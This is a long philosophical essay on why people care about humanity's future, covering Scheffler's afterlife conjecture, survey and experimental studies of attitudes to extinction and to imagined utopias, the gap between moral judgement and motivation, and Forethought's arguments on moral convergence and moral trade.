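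Humanity will end eventually. In Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall*, nine-year-old Alvy Singer refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. This is funny because the end is billions of years away, but Scheffler thinks Alvy might have a point if the end were due soon after his own death. To stay calm, we only need humanity to last for a long and indefinite time. This may be because we can't factor billions of years into everyday judgements, which wouldn't justify our calm.

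According to Hiller, the philosopher Mark Johnston compared Scheffler's argument to a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays early investors with later investors' money. The comparison damages the argument if each generation's activities get all their value from the next generation, because the last generation's activities would then have no value, and neither would any earlier generation's. But Scheffler's claim is weaker. A cure for cancer, for example, would help the patients who took it even if nobody came after them.

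### The comparison with our own survival

Everyone now alive will die fairly soon, but world leaders don't treat this as a crisis. The infertile world differs only in that no one new is born, and people there treat this as a catastrophe. Scheffler concludes that, in certain respects, the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival and that of the people we love.

Hiller argues that this reasoning is fallacious. People in the infertile world lack two things, later generations and indefinitely long lives of their own, and the catastrophe may lie in lacking both. Hiller compares them to a traveller crossing a desert with a dozen apples, a dozen oranges and no water:

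| What the traveller has | Value |
|---|---|
| Apples and oranges | 110 |
| Oranges only | 100 |
| Apples only | 100 |
| Neither | 0 |

If a traveller has apples and oranges and the apples go bad first, the traveller loses 10 units of value. If the oranges then go bad too, the traveller loses another 100. This doesn't make oranges more valuable than apples, since if the oranges had gone bad first, losing them would have meant a loss of 10 and losing the apples a loss of 100. We are like a traveller who has only oranges, because we can't live indefinitely ourselves. That is partly why losing later generations would be terrible for us.

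For a fairer test, suppose that humanity has long known it will die out, and a kind god offers a choice. New generations can follow the present one, or everyone now alive can live for as long as humanity would otherwise have lasted, but with no successors. Hiller suspects that many people, if not most, would choose the long lives. Both this suspicion and the afterlife conjecture are guesses.

Scheffler's own test is a choice between dying sooner while humanity survives and living longer while everyone else dies at once. He would choose the first without hesitating, and suspects many others would too. But the second option also kills everyone he knows and leaves him alone on Earth, so his choice is weak evidence of how much he values later generations.

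Hiller's objection doesn't affect the afterlife conjecture. In Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, Johnston treats the despair as a response to a separate catastrophe, which we can understand regardless of how people feel about their own deaths. Somebody who would trade all later generations for a million years of life might still find the infertile world unbearable, since nobody can offer them the trade. Hiller replies that such a person doesn't value later generations at the deepest level, and so shouldn't be very motivated to help them. This doesn't seem to follow, since a teacher who would rather have been a concert pianist can still care deeply about her pupils.

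### Four reasons to care about later generations

Philosophers often explain our concern for the future by beneficence, the duty to help later people's lives go well. In his 2018 book *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, Scheffler adds four kinds of reason that don't start from that duty.

We have reasons of interest because many of our activities would lose value without later generations. The value of making bridges safer in earthquakes, for example, depends on people continuing to cross them. Reasons of love come from an attachment to humanity, which makes its end distressing, as harm to a loved one is. Crocker (2021), in *Is It Future Generations That Are Important?*, reports that Scheffler approvingly quotes the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who thought it would be a great shame if "this great biological and spiritual adventure" stopped.

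Reasons of valuation concern the other things that would disappear with humanity, such as beautiful singing, family celebrations and good jokes. Reasons of reciprocity arise because later people depend on us to leave them a habitable planet, while many of our projects would have no point without them.

Scheffler traces these reasons to what the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *2015 Lectures* calls a "conservative disposition", a tendency, unrelated to party politics, to preserve and sustain what we value. To value something, in his sense, is to believe that it is valuable, feel distress when it is harmed, and see reasons to protect it. You might believe that a stranger's antique rug is as fine as the one your grandparents left you, and still have a special reason to look after yours. He thinks we can form such attachments only to things that exist or have existed, which is why a concern for the future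 can grow out of attachments to the present and the past.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen illustrated this sort of conservatism with two ways of improving the world. You can add something worth 5 units without destroying anything, or add something worth 10 by destroying something worth 5. Both leave the world better by 5, so someone who only wants to maximise value is indifferent. Cohen prefers the first because the second destroys a particular valuable thing. Scheffler largely agrees, though he thinks stronger reasons can outweigh this one. He also argues that conservatism allows plenty of change, because humans have always invented new ways of living, and preserving humanity means letting them continue to do so.

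### A happy future that inherits nothing

Suppose that humanity dies out peacefully, and a distant alien species that has never heard of us fills the galaxy with happy lives. A hedonist who accepts the total view would see no loss as long as the species produced as much pleasure as we would have, but someone with Scheffler's attachments would see a large loss. Even if the new species sang and told jokes, the bridges would stand unused, nobody would sing our songs, and there would be no humans left to love.

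Crocker asks whether the loss is mainly one of descent or of culture. Imagine that aliens kidnap the residents of Calgary and bring up their children in complete ignorance of life on Earth. Crocker thinks we would still wish these humans well and might love them as members of our species, but our reasons of interest, valuation and reciprocity would be gone. Then imagine that different aliens crash-land among James's last humans, who are now in their seventies, and eagerly take up Earth's culture. They argue about whether Hamlet was really mad, and one helps a man called Bob to enlarge his collection of bottle caps. The last humans might still regret their extinction, but much less than if their culture were dying with them. (Crocker thinks that whether AI heirs would do as well depends almost entirely on whether they could be conscious.)

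Scheffler gives more weight to descent, and wants each generation to produce the next in the familiar way. In his 2012 lectures, he considered a new species of non-human persons appearing just as humans vanished. He thought this might be some consolation, depending on what they were like and how their history was related to ours, but he doubted that it would seem as good to us as our own survival. He also thinks humanity's survival matters to us even though later people will hold some values we wouldn't welcome. So if values drifted slowly over ten thousand years until nobody shared our aims, the future could still contain something he cares about, because the people in it would be our descendants.

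Other philosophers have tried to say what we are attached to. Wallace thinks we love humanity as a species with a long history of cultural and personal meanings, so a chain of births alone wouldn't be enough. He adds that most meaningful human activities depend on our biological limits, and could lose their value if people changed human nature too much. A marathon might mean little to runners redesigned to finish it in ten minutes. Metz (2016), in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, argues that what matters is our attachment to humanity, not our contribution to it. If so, we could care about descendants who had forgotten everything we did for them. *On the love for humanity and future generations* (2025) defends a qualified claim that we love humanity, based on our reactions to various possible futures.

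All these attachments may seem parochial, because they make us mind that the strangers aren't human even if their lives are as good as ours would have been. Crocker points out that pride in lines of descent has encouraged war, genocide and racism. Scheffler's distinction between valuing something and believing it valuable partly answers this worry. Parents who rescue their own child first needn't think that other children matter less. Similarly, someone can mourn humanity and accept that the strangers' galaxy contains just as much value.

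But this answer covers only how people feel, and they may also have to choose. Suppose we could save the human line only by preventing a thousand times as many happy strangers from existing. Cohen's example doesn't help here, because its two options add equal value. Someone who always chose the human line, however many strangers this kept from existing, would be treating the strangers' lives as worth almost nothing, whatever they said they believed.

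### Whether the attachments add anything

In a 2019 review of Scheffler's book, the philosopher Hilary Greaves agrees that we have powerful reasons to care about future generations but doubts that his reasons differ much from the utilitarian ones. She thinks reasons of love and valuation mostly describe the fact that we care, without explaining why we should. Reasons of interest might mean that later generations are useful to us because they make our lives more worthwhile. She finds it "somewhat grotesque" to dwell on that when the happiness of quadrillions of people is at stake.

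Scheffler rejects this reading. He says we have an interest in later people's survival partly because they already matter to us. Greaves answers that reasons of interest then add nothing to whatever made those people matter in the first place. She also isn't sure that our lives are more valuable if others follow, and she suspects that wanting to be needed isn't entirely healthy. In her view, future people matter, we are decent enough to recognise this, and so we come to love humanity and enjoy helping it.

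This is plausible when the alternative to a human future is nothing at all, because love and utilitarian concern then favour the same outcome. They favour different outcomes when the alternative is a galaxy of happy strangers. If we loved humanity only because we recognised that future people's welfare matters, the strangers should satisfy us completely. Anyone who would not be satisfied has a further reason to want a human future, and Greaves would have to say whether that reason is a good one or a bias.

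In *Meaning and Value Across the Generations*, Scheffler (2021) presents his reasons as a supplement to moral ones. He argues that a sense of obligation may not motivate enough people to deal with climate change and nuclear weapons. This is a reason to think the attachments are useful motives, but they could still be biases.

Cholbi (2015) argues in *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality* that people need not share Scheffler's outlook to want humanity to continue. Take someone who thinks that only experiences matter, judges everything by its consequences, has no special wish to preserve what exists and doesn't need to feel at home in the future. This person can still dread extinction, because the last generation would grieve and see its plans fail, and because a shorter human history would leave less time for good experiences. Cholbi concludes that such people have reasons to dread extinction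 at least as strong as Scheffler's. Our distress at the asteroid is therefore poor evidence that we are conservative in his sense. Cholbi allows that Scheffler may have meant only that the distress suggests this outlook, not that it proves it, in which case the objection only weakens his evidence.

Cholbi accepts that these reasons depend on the facts. If later generations would have miserable lives, the person he describes could prefer that they never existed. The same person should prefer strangers to humans if the strangers would have better experiences. The asteroid would dismay Cholbi's person and Scheffler's equally, but they would disagree about whether the strangers could make up for it.

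### What people say about extinction

Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a bigger difference between the first two, but he thought the difference between the last two was bigger, because only the third outcome destroys humanity's whole future. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's expectation with 1,251 British participants and 855 Americans. They replaced the wars with unspecified catastrophes that kill 80 or 100 per cent of people, so that recovery from the smaller one would be more plausible.

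Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Most put no catastrophe first and extinction last, and Schubert and colleagues then asked these people which difference was greater. If they chose the difference between 80 and 100 per cent, they counted as finding extinction "uniquely bad". Each participant saw one of five versions:

| Version | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
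| It kills zebras | 44% | 35% |
| It makes people sterile | 47% | 29% |
| It kills people, with a reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| It kills people, but any survivors' descendants reach a utopia | 77% | 67% |

In the utopia version, humanity lives on for a very long time in a future "better than today in every conceivable way", with no war, crime or depression. Humanity still reaches this future if 80 per cent of people die, once the population has recovered, and only extinction prevents it. The share of Oxford students who found extinction uniquely bad rose from 37 per cent in the basic version to 77 per cent in the utopia version. Among people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause, the share was 86 per cent in the basic version and 95 per cent in the utopia version, though this group had only 65 people across the two versions.

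Schubert and colleagues conclude that people usually focus on the immediate deaths and neglect the long-term future, and that they care how good that future would be. The second conclusion rests mainly on the gap between the reminder and the utopia, which was 27 percentage points in both countries. But participants given the utopia version were also told that extinction would destroy "all of human knowledge and culture", which the reminder didn't mention, so some of the gap may come from attachment to that culture. The utopia was also a human one, so the results don't show whether people would have been content for beings other than humans to enjoy it.

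The sterility version is the closest to James's novel. If 80 per cent of people become sterile, the rest can still have children and humanity can continue, so Scheffler's account suggests that the step to 100 per cent should seem much worse. Fewer than half of the participants agreed, and in the United States the result wasn't significantly different from the basic version. This suggests that most people don't see the special importance of humanity's survival just by reading a short description of its end. It doesn't refute the afterlife conjecture, which is about what would happen to people's motivation if they lived in a world where humanity was about to end. Scheffler also says that we take later generations so much for granted that we don't notice how much we rely on them.

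More recent surveys provide some evidence about people's reasons. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, surveyed two American samples and one Chinese sample. In each, between 66 and 70 per cent of people thought extinction within a century would be bad, and fewer than one in ten thought it would be good. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the failure to protect future generations and the pain of those who died. On average, participants thought extinction would be bad even if it involved no suffering. The loss of progress fits Scheffler's conservatism well, while the duty to protect future generations is closer to the moral view he wanted to supplement.

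When Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction on its own, 63 per cent of an American sample agreed that reducing the risk should be society's highest priority. Another American sample ranked reducing the risk sixth out of eight issues, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Participants may have thought extinction too unlikely to come first. In the first sample, the median estimate of the chance of extinction within a century was 5 per cent, but the median chance that would justify making it the top priority was 30 per cent.

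## Utopias that people admire but do not work for

Most people say that human extinction would be terrible, yet they rank preventing it below healthcare and poverty. Psychologists have found a similar gap between what people say about ideal societies and what they are motivated to do. In *Greens or space invaders*, Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues had each online participant read a description of one of two ideal cities. People who liked one of the cities more also tended to want to change society, but this link barely held for the other city.

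### A green city and a city of robots

The first study had 124 participants from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. One group imagined an ecologically friendly city with clean energy, plenty of plants and animals, and "just enough to share so that nobody lives in poverty". Another imagined a technologically advanced city where everyone is wealthy and robots and computers meet almost every need and desire. A third group described an ordinary day in their own lives, for comparison.

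The two groups that imagined a city then rated it on a seven-point scale. The green city averaged 5.02 and the high-technology city 4.50, a difference that could easily be chance. Everyone also said how strongly they wanted to do something to improve the world. The group averages were 5.13 for the green city, 5.08 for the high-technology city and 4.73 for the ordinary day, and these differences could also be chance. So imagining a utopia didn't noticeably make people more eager to change society.

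Within the groups, people who liked the green city more also had a stronger wish to change society (d = 0.89, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.4). For the high-technology city, this link was weak and statistically unreliable (d = 0.26, or a correlation of about 0.1). People who liked either city more also tended to want to escape into an ideal world and forget the current one.

Fernando and colleagues gave participants a bonus dollar, which they could keep or share among four charities. In the green group, each extra point of liking roughly doubled the odds of giving to the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation. In the high-technology group, liking made no difference. The study found weaker evidence of the same pattern for public broadcasting, and no reliable evidence of it for the Salvation Army or a cancer charity. But admirers of the robot city could not give to a charity that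 develops robots, so the test favoured the green city.

A more serious problem is that the experimenters chose which city people imagined but not how much they liked it. Those who loved the green city probably included many environmentalists, who would have supported the Sierra Club anyway. People who are enthusiastic about robots aren't especially likely to sign petitions or give to campaigns. The pattern could therefore arise even if imagining the cities changed nobody's motivation. The groups were also small, about 40 people per city, so the study can't rule out a modest link between liking the high-technology city and wanting to work for it.

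### Whether ordinary people can help

The second study used the same descriptions with 288 people from the same marketplace. It added questions about whether ordinary people could help bring the city about, how hard participants try to improve the environment and the economy, and how likely they were to take actions such as signing an environmental petition.

| Average rating out of 7 | Green city | High-technology city | Ordinary day |
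|---|---|---|---|
| Liking the city | 5.54 | 4.25 | – |
| Ordinary people can help | 5.12 | 4.43 | – |
| Striving for the environment | 5.00 | 4.69 | 4.46 |
| Striving for the economy | 5.32 | 5.39 | 5.09 |
| Likely to act for the environment | 4.05 | 3.27 | 3.35 |

This time the green city raised people's intentions to act, compared with both other groups. Participants were randomly assigned to a city, so prior environmentalism can't easily explain the result. But reading about clean air may only have reminded people to care about it. The high-technology city also scored lower than before. Its average of 4.25 is barely above the neutral point of the scale, so many of these participants didn't admire it to begin with.

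Fernando and colleagues explain the difference by "participative efficacy", meaning the belief that ordinary people can make a difference. Anyone can join a protest or buy less, but few people can invent a robot. In their analysis, the green city strengthened this belief, and people who held it tried harder to help the environment, especially if they liked the city. Liking the city did not reliably strengthen the link between this belief and specific intentions, such as signing a petition.

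The explanation is plausible, but the experimenters only measured the belief that ordinary citizens could help and didn't change it. People who held this belief also reported striving harder for the economy, even though economic striving was almost the same for the two cities. Some participants may simply feel capable and energetic about everything.

People may also think that new technology will arrive whether or not they work for it. According to *Collective future thinking in cultural dynamics* (2025), people often expect human capacities to grow while communities become less cohesive, unless someone acts. Thinking about the future then moves them to do what they believe will strengthen their communities. Someone with this outlook could want both technology and close communities but work only for the communities.

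This would also fit an earlier finding. *Functions of Utopia* (Fernando, Burden and colleagues, 2018) found that imagining their own ideal society made people more inclined to criticise and change the existing one. The effect seemed to come from contrasting the ideal with the present. If people think the present is already leading to the robot city, the contrast would give them less reason to act.

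Imagining a future can also move people to act through the emotions it produces. *The Future Will Be Green, or Not at All*, by Daysh, Thomas and colleagues, reports two experiments in which imagining a society that had adapted to climate change indirectly encouraged collective climate action by making people hopeful. In the second experiment, imagining a dystopia also encouraged action indirectly, by making people afraid.

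### Warmth and morality

Participants in the utopia experiments were not told whether the inhabitants of either city were friendly, but they made their own assumptions. When liking was equal, they expected the green city to be warmer, fairer and happier than the high-technology one. They rated life in the high-technology city as less warm than other participants rated their own ordinary days.

Bain, Hornsey and colleagues (2013), in *Collective futures*, had already found that this matters. In eight studies, a total of 595 participants imagined society in 2050 after some change. The change was limiting climate change in one study, relaxing abortion laws in another, legalising marijuana in a third, and a religious group becoming more powerful in the other five. Participants predicted how the change would affect crime, inequality, education and technology, as well as people's values and how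 warm, moral and competent people would be. Participants also said what they would do or support today.

Only expected benevolence, meaning warmth and morality, was consistently linked to present support once the other predictions were taken into account. For example, believing that legal marijuana would make people kinder was a more dependable sign of support than believing it would reduce crime. The link may partly run the other way, since people who already favour a change have a motive to predict that it will make everyone nicer. But they could as easily have predicted less crime or better schools, and those predictions didn't track support in every setting.

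If people mainly support futures they expect to be kind, a description that lists robots and riches leaves out much of what they look for. This explanation differs from the finding by Hornsey and colleagues that most people's ideals stop well short of the maximum. A preference for moderation might explain why some people disliked a city that meets almost every desire, but not why those who liked it were no more eager to act.

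### How many generations people care about

Some people may not work for a utopia they admire because they expect it to arrive long after they die. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, in *Mapping prescriptive beliefs on seventh generation stewardship*, asked 603 Americans how many future generations we should have in mind when making collective decisions, counting 25 years as one generation. (The title refers to the Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, principle that decisions should take account of the seventh generation.) Most participants cared less about more distant generations, and their average answer was about nine generations. About a fifth cared equally about near and distant generations, and their average answer was 19.

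These figures depend on how researchers ask the question. The overall average in that study was about 11. *Americans Underestimate National Levels of Concern for Future Generations* (Law, Young and Syropoulos, 2025) asked 500 Americans a similar question, limited answers to between 0 and 50, and found an average of 17.

The same 500 people also sorted the present generation and the next 50 into circles of moral concern. On average, they stopped caring after about 28 generations, or roughly 700 years. But the standard deviation was 21, close to the maximum of about 25 for answers between 0 and 50 with that average. Many people must therefore have cared about only a few generations, and many others about nearly all of them.

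Another 500 people guessed how many generations ahead the average American's concern would end, and their guesses averaged 21. Law and colleagues suggest that underestimating others' concern discourages action, because people are less likely to join a collective effort if they think few others care. Law and Syropoulos (2026) add that people may underestimate concern for future generations because others rarely voice it in conversation, the media or politics. The surveys didn't test whether correcting the mistake would make anyone do more.

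People who care about somebody 700 years away may still care very little. In the 15 studies of *Future generations hold the lowest moral standing* (2026), people gave future generations less moral concern than they gave to present-day outgroups and to nature. This held even when caring about one group took nothing away from another.

People may lack motivation to work for a future utopia more because its inhabitants are strangers than because it is far off. In *Social discounting outpredicts temporal discounting in intergenerational judgment*, Law, Amormino and colleagues (2026) studied 5,801 undergraduates in 12 countries. Students tended to value benefits to future generations less if they gave much less weight to benefits that go to strangers or that come later, but the discounting of strangers was the better predictor. Making a utopia's inhabitants seem less like strangers might therefore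 motivate people more than bringing its date forward. The attachments to humanity that Scheffler describes might have this effect.

People's answers to such questions are somewhat related to what they do. *Toward a psychology of intergenerational futures thinking* describes two studies that each followed people for a year. Concern for future generations was stable over that time, and people who were more concerned later reported more collective action for the future, though not more charitable giving in general. Participants reported their own actions and may have wanted to seem consistent.

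### Judging that something is good and being moved by it

If someone sincerely praises the high-technology city but feels no urge to help build it, an internalist, who thinks that a real moral judgement always motivates, would say that this person may only be repeating what people usually call good. An externalist finds nothing puzzling here, because somebody with severe depression can be sure that a friend's happiness matters and still feel no motivation to help.

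The experiments can't show which of these views is right. Internalists require only some motivation, which may be too weak for a questionnaire to detect or may be outweighed by tiredness and other plans. Participants also rated statements such as "This is the kind of society that I would love to live in", rather than making a moral judgement. A person can love the idea of living on a private island without thinking it would make the world better. Even somebody who thinks a city would make the world better may not think that they in particular should do anything about it.

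Most motivation is directed at particular things. An admirer of the green city may want clean rivers and more birds. Forethought describes people as having "a bunch of things they like", including their own power, and wanting more of those. Someone motivated by the good *de dicto*, meaning whatever turns out to be good, would start working for the robot city if convinced it was better, even if it had little appeal for them.

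Its birthday example shows that ignorance isn't always the obstacle. The person buying the present already suspects what they would conclude after long reflection, and expects that the conclusion would motivate them by then, but they have no wish now to obey the person they would become.

It isn't obvious that they should have such a wish. Few people would be pleased to learn that they got a present only because no stranger could make better use of the money. Loving someone seems to involve wanting good things for them, whatever an ideal theory says. But people who are moved only by particular things have nothing to redirect them if they have picked the wrong ones. A concern for the poor would be enough to make Alice change her way of helping them if it turned out to be harmful, but if something other than helping the poor turned out to matter far more, only a concern for the good itself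 would lead her to work on that instead.

### A correct morality that leaves people cold

MacAskill and Moorhouse use this gap between judgement and motive to argue that people might discover the truth about ethics and still not act on it. Their argument assumes that there are objective moral facts, and goes roughly like this:

1. The correct moral view doesn't depend on what humans happen to want, so it could be very far from what they want now.
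2. If externalism is true, people could come to believe this view and be no more inclined to act on it.
3. If internalism is true, believing it would motivate them. But they may not want to acquire such motives, so they may avoid the arguments that would convince them.
4. Either way, we shouldn't be confident that people will act on the correct view.

Much better advice might not help. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to act on it rather than whether it is mistaken. People with superintelligent advisers could do the same, for example by asking only for conclusions that fit their religion or put biological humans first. People who are willing to listen may still be unable to understand the advice. Forethought compares this to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. Even if an argument would persuade the priest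 after a million years of thought, it might not persuade him in an afternoon.

The third step is the weakest. People can't always tell in advance where an argument leads, and some let themselves be persuaded of things that require sacrifice, such as that they should stop eating meat. Children could also grow up with a strange morality, so no one would have to convert adults who already had other aims. The first step is uncertain too, because the correct view might be quite close to an ordinary concern for others' happiness and suffering. But the conclusion is only that we shouldn't be confident, and these replies don't justify confidence.

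If there are no objective moral facts, what is good by a person's standards is probably closer to what they want, so motivating them to work for it is less of a problem. Different people might still disagree about what is good.

### Two readings of a missing motive

When someone admires a future but does nothing to bring it about, their inaction may be a clue to their values. They might call a society ideal because it is wealthy and comfortable, but they may also care about warmth or having something useful to do. Wealth and comfort are then only a proxy for what they value, and the proxy doesn't motivate them. Similarly, a hedonist who feels no pull towards a universe of hedonium might suspect that they value something besides pleasure.

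The inaction may instead show nothing about what people value. They may fully endorse the future but find it too distant to hold their attention, not know how to help, expect it to happen without them, or prefer to spend their time and money on themselves. Many people who want an end to malaria have never done anything about it, and we don't infer from this that they see something good in the disease.

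Researchers can tell these readings apart by removing an obstacle and seeing whether the motive appears, which they have done mostly with climate change. Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026), in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, tested 17 ways of encouraging climate advocacy. According to the summary, which covers 31,324 people in the United States, the most consistently effective one stressed that people can achieve something together and that acting feels good. It raised advocacy by up to 10 percentage points. Some people therefore start to act without any change in the future they are offered, but because the message combined two ideas, we can't credit the whole effect to people feeling less helpless.

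Making the future feel closer has done less. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation raised support for climate policies by 2.6 points out of 100. Making climate change feel closer raised belief in it by 2.3 points. Participants could also do a tedious number-checking task, and each page they completed paid for a real tree. No intervention led them to plant more trees than the comparison group, and both the letter and making climate change feel closer seemed to reduce planting.

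The interventions that reduced planting were also the longest, so some people may have run out of patience. After adjusting for time, Vlasceanu and colleagues found that five interventions increased planting, but the letter and the intervention that made climate change feel closer were not among them. It seems easier to change what people say about the future than to get them to do something tedious for it.

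Law and colleagues had more success in changing expressed concern. They asked some participants to imagine picking up broken glass from a hiking trail so that nobody would get hurt, and then to think about arguments that future people matter. This extended concern from about 250 years to about 1,000, though the underlying effect was modest (about a third of a standard deviation). Average concern declines slowly over distant generations, so raising it a little everywhere greatly delays the point where it falls below a threshold. The researchers didn't test whether anyone would act on the extra concern.

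Self-interest is harder to remove. In one study in *Why Poverty in the Present Matters for Intergenerational Concern*, people randomly given more resources gave more to future generations, but not a larger share of what they had. Forethought estimates that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of what their wealth could earn. So a lack of money doesn't seem to be the main reason people don't give more. Either their own wants grow with their means or they never cared much about the other uses of the money, and these figures are consistent with both explanations.

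All of this evidence is indirect, because preventing damage to a familiar world is different from building an unfamiliar one. A better experiment would start with people who like the high-technology city and change one thing at a time. The two readings make different predictions:

| Change | If the description leaves out what people care about | If something else holds people back |
|---|---|---|
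| The robots give people more time for their friends | Admirers start wanting to build the city | Little changes |
| Ordinary people can pay into a fund that speeds up the work | Little changes | Admirers pay in |
| The city will come only if people push for it | Little changes | Admirers push for it |
| People can choose the city for distant strangers by pressing a free button | Many choose something else or don't bother | Most press the button |

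Both readings could be partly true, and the changes aren't fully separate. Anyone can be a good friend, so adding friendship to the city might also make people feel more able to help build it. Experimenters would have to measure that feeling too. The button removes the effort and the helplessness but not the distance in time, so experimenters should offer it for a city that opens next year and for one that opens in a thousand years. If people press it only for the city that opens next year, distance in time is the likely explanation.

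Asking people how they feel about being unmoved would also help. If someone wishes they cared more about the distant city, they resemble a smoker who wants to quit, and their inaction is poor evidence of what they value on reflection. Someone who has thought carefully and is content not to care gives much better evidence that their praise left something out.

How much that evidence matters depends on what makes a future good. If a future is good by a person's standards only when they would want it on reflection, a settled lack of interest counts directly against it. If there are objective moral facts, the lack of interest may reflect only something about the person, just as someone's indifference to a stranger's pain doesn't make the pain less bad.

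## A future shared between people who disagree about what is good

People who care about particular goods, rather than whatever turns out to be best, will probably work towards different futures. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* asks whether they could all get most of what they want. In its central example, most people would be content with common-sense utopia, the free, happy and abundant world that needs only a tiny part of the universe, while a minority are total utilitarians. The majority builds its utopia in the Milky Way, and the utilitarians fill every other galaxy within reach with whatever they think best.

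The utilitarians give up only one of the roughly 20 billion galaxies within reach, and the majority loses very little because it had hardly any use for the others. Each side gets a future close to its ideal, even if it thinks the other side is wasting its share. Nobody would need such a deal if everyone eventually agreed about ethics.

### Why agreement can't be assumed

Many moral disputes are about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Even so, people may not share the same basic values. Much of today's agreement is about means, such as health, and some of it comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church, for example, endorsed polygamy until the US government pressed it hard to stop. In 1890 its president announced a divine revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

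People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their views could move much further apart as they do more. Forethought compares them to walkers who set off from the same spot. After 10 metres they must still be close together, but after 100 miles a slight difference in direction will have taken them far apart. Forethought also describes reflection as a partly random walk through possible moral views. If two people start at the same point and each take n random steps of length 1, the typical distance between them is about √(2n), which is 14 after 100 steps and 141 after 10,000. The steps may also get longer once people can redesign their own minds and consult AI advisers with different training.

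The comparison with walkers assumes that nothing draws people's values together as they reflect. If good arguments lead people who start with different values toward the same conclusions, more reflection will bring them closer.

Objective moral facts might lead people with different values to converge. If there are none, Forethought thinks convergence is unlikely, because ethics has many "free parameters", meaning choices that logic and evidence leave open. Two classical utilitarians would have to agree on which kinds of experience are best and which physical structures produce pleasure most efficiently. People who value several goods would also have to agree on how to trade them off. The method of reflection has free parameters too, such as how much to trust intuitions over simple theories and how far people are willing to move from their present values.

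Suppose there are 20 such questions with two possible answers each. Two people who answer at random will agree on all 20 about one time in a million. If their shared human nature gives them a 90 per cent chance of agreeing on each question, they will agree on all 20 about 12 per cent of the time. Nobody knows which figure is more realistic, or how many questions there are.

Exact agreement matters only if small differences in values lead to large losses, and in the earlier budget example they often didn't. The free-parameter argument therefore depends on Forethought's other claim, that mostly-great futures are a narrow target.

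Past moral progress is weaker evidence that people's values tend to converge than it may seem. Many societies have abolished slavery and extended rights to women, and even most dictatorships now claim to be democracies. But we judge the past by modern values, so we should expect history to look better as it approaches them. The trend may also owe a lot to circumstances. If China had industrialised first, modern values might be less individualistic. If liberal values spread because they helped industrial economies grow, they may stop spreading once human labour has no economic value.

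By some standards, there has been less progress than people think. A total utilitarian may regard smaller families as an enormous loss, since the United States would have over a billion people if its fertility rate had never fallen below four. Factory farming didn't exist in 1900, and it now kills more than 70 billion land animals a year. Victims who could protest and strike drove much of the past progress. Farmed animals and people who don't exist yet can't do either, and designers could make digital minds that never complain.

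### The best case for convergence

Perhaps people disagree about ethics because they are bad at reasoning about it. Bostrom compared our most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs. Advanced AI could correct people's factual mistakes and faulty reasoning. It could also let each person run billions of simulated reflections, each covering millions of years of thought from a different starting point. If most of these reached the same ethical views, that would be strong evidence that reflection tends to lead towards those views.

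Forethought thinks convergence is most plausible if something about the world draws different minds to the same values. The arguments for the correct view might be much stronger than those for any other, or people might be able to tell directly that a good experience is good by having it. Either would probably influence aliens and AIs as well as humans, so Forethought doubts the common view that humans would converge with one another but not with AIs. Shared human preferences seem too weak to settle so many free parameters, and anything strong enough would probably affect other minds too.

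If nobody's values converge with anybody else's, it may seem that each person should seek as much power as possible. Forethought considers someone who has a billionth of the world's power and increases it a hundredfold. By that person's standards, this raises the value of the future by about one part in a million. If there is broad convergence, the future is already worth far more, and Forethought thinks the same person could add more than one part in a million by making humanity's survival more likely or its future better.

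Agreement would achieve little if people didn't act on it, but wealth might help with that. Suppose someone with R dollars spends s on themselves and the rest on doing good, and wants to maximise

1,000,000 · ln(s) + (R − s).

The derivative is 1,000,000/s − 1, which is zero when s is 1,000,000, so the best choice is to spend $1 million on themselves, however rich they are. With $1.1 million they give away 9 per cent of their money, and with $1 billion they give away 99.9 per cent. A very rich society could therefore spend most of its money on doing good, even if its members only weakly wish to.

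But the desires that keep growing as people get richer may not be desires to do good. Some people might want galaxies as collector's items, shrines to themselves, or works of art larger than a rival's. Billionaires today give away a small share of their wealth, which doesn't suggest that wealth alone makes people altruistic.

Patience might also favour altruists. People who care about future generations may save more, and someone whose wealth grows by 5 per cent a year will, after 500 years, be about 120 times richer than someone who started with the same amount and earned 4 per cent. But people may divide up the galaxies long before then, and selfish people and misguided ideologues can also be patient.

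The future might also go well without anyone aiming at the good. The world became much richer because people traded for their own benefit, though few of them were trying to make the whole world rich. Forethought accepts that self-interest could make the future far better than the present, but doubts that it would come close to the best. Self-interested people have little reason to create happy strangers, and they might create unhappy digital servants. Knowledge and feats of engineering may also be valuable in themselves, and almost any civilisation will produce some of both. But a civilisation that values them for their own sake will produce far more than one that values them only for their uses.

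### How moral trade works

People with different values can trade without changing their minds. A millionaire who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait can get most of them with a tiny share of the world's wealth, because most of the owners would rather have the money. People can also trade for moral reasons, which the philosopher Toby Ord discussed in his 2015 article "Moral Trade". If Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, Bob can start recycling in return for Annie not littering, and both will think the world is better.

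The utilitarians in the galaxy example might start with only 1 per cent of everything. To get the majority's galaxies, they have to offer something in return. They could give up their share of the Milky Way, where the majority wants to live. They could let the majority have its benefits first, since many people want benefits soon and a utilitarian doesn't mind waiting. Or they could take on risks that others would rather avoid, such as the risk that aliens have already settled a distant galaxy.

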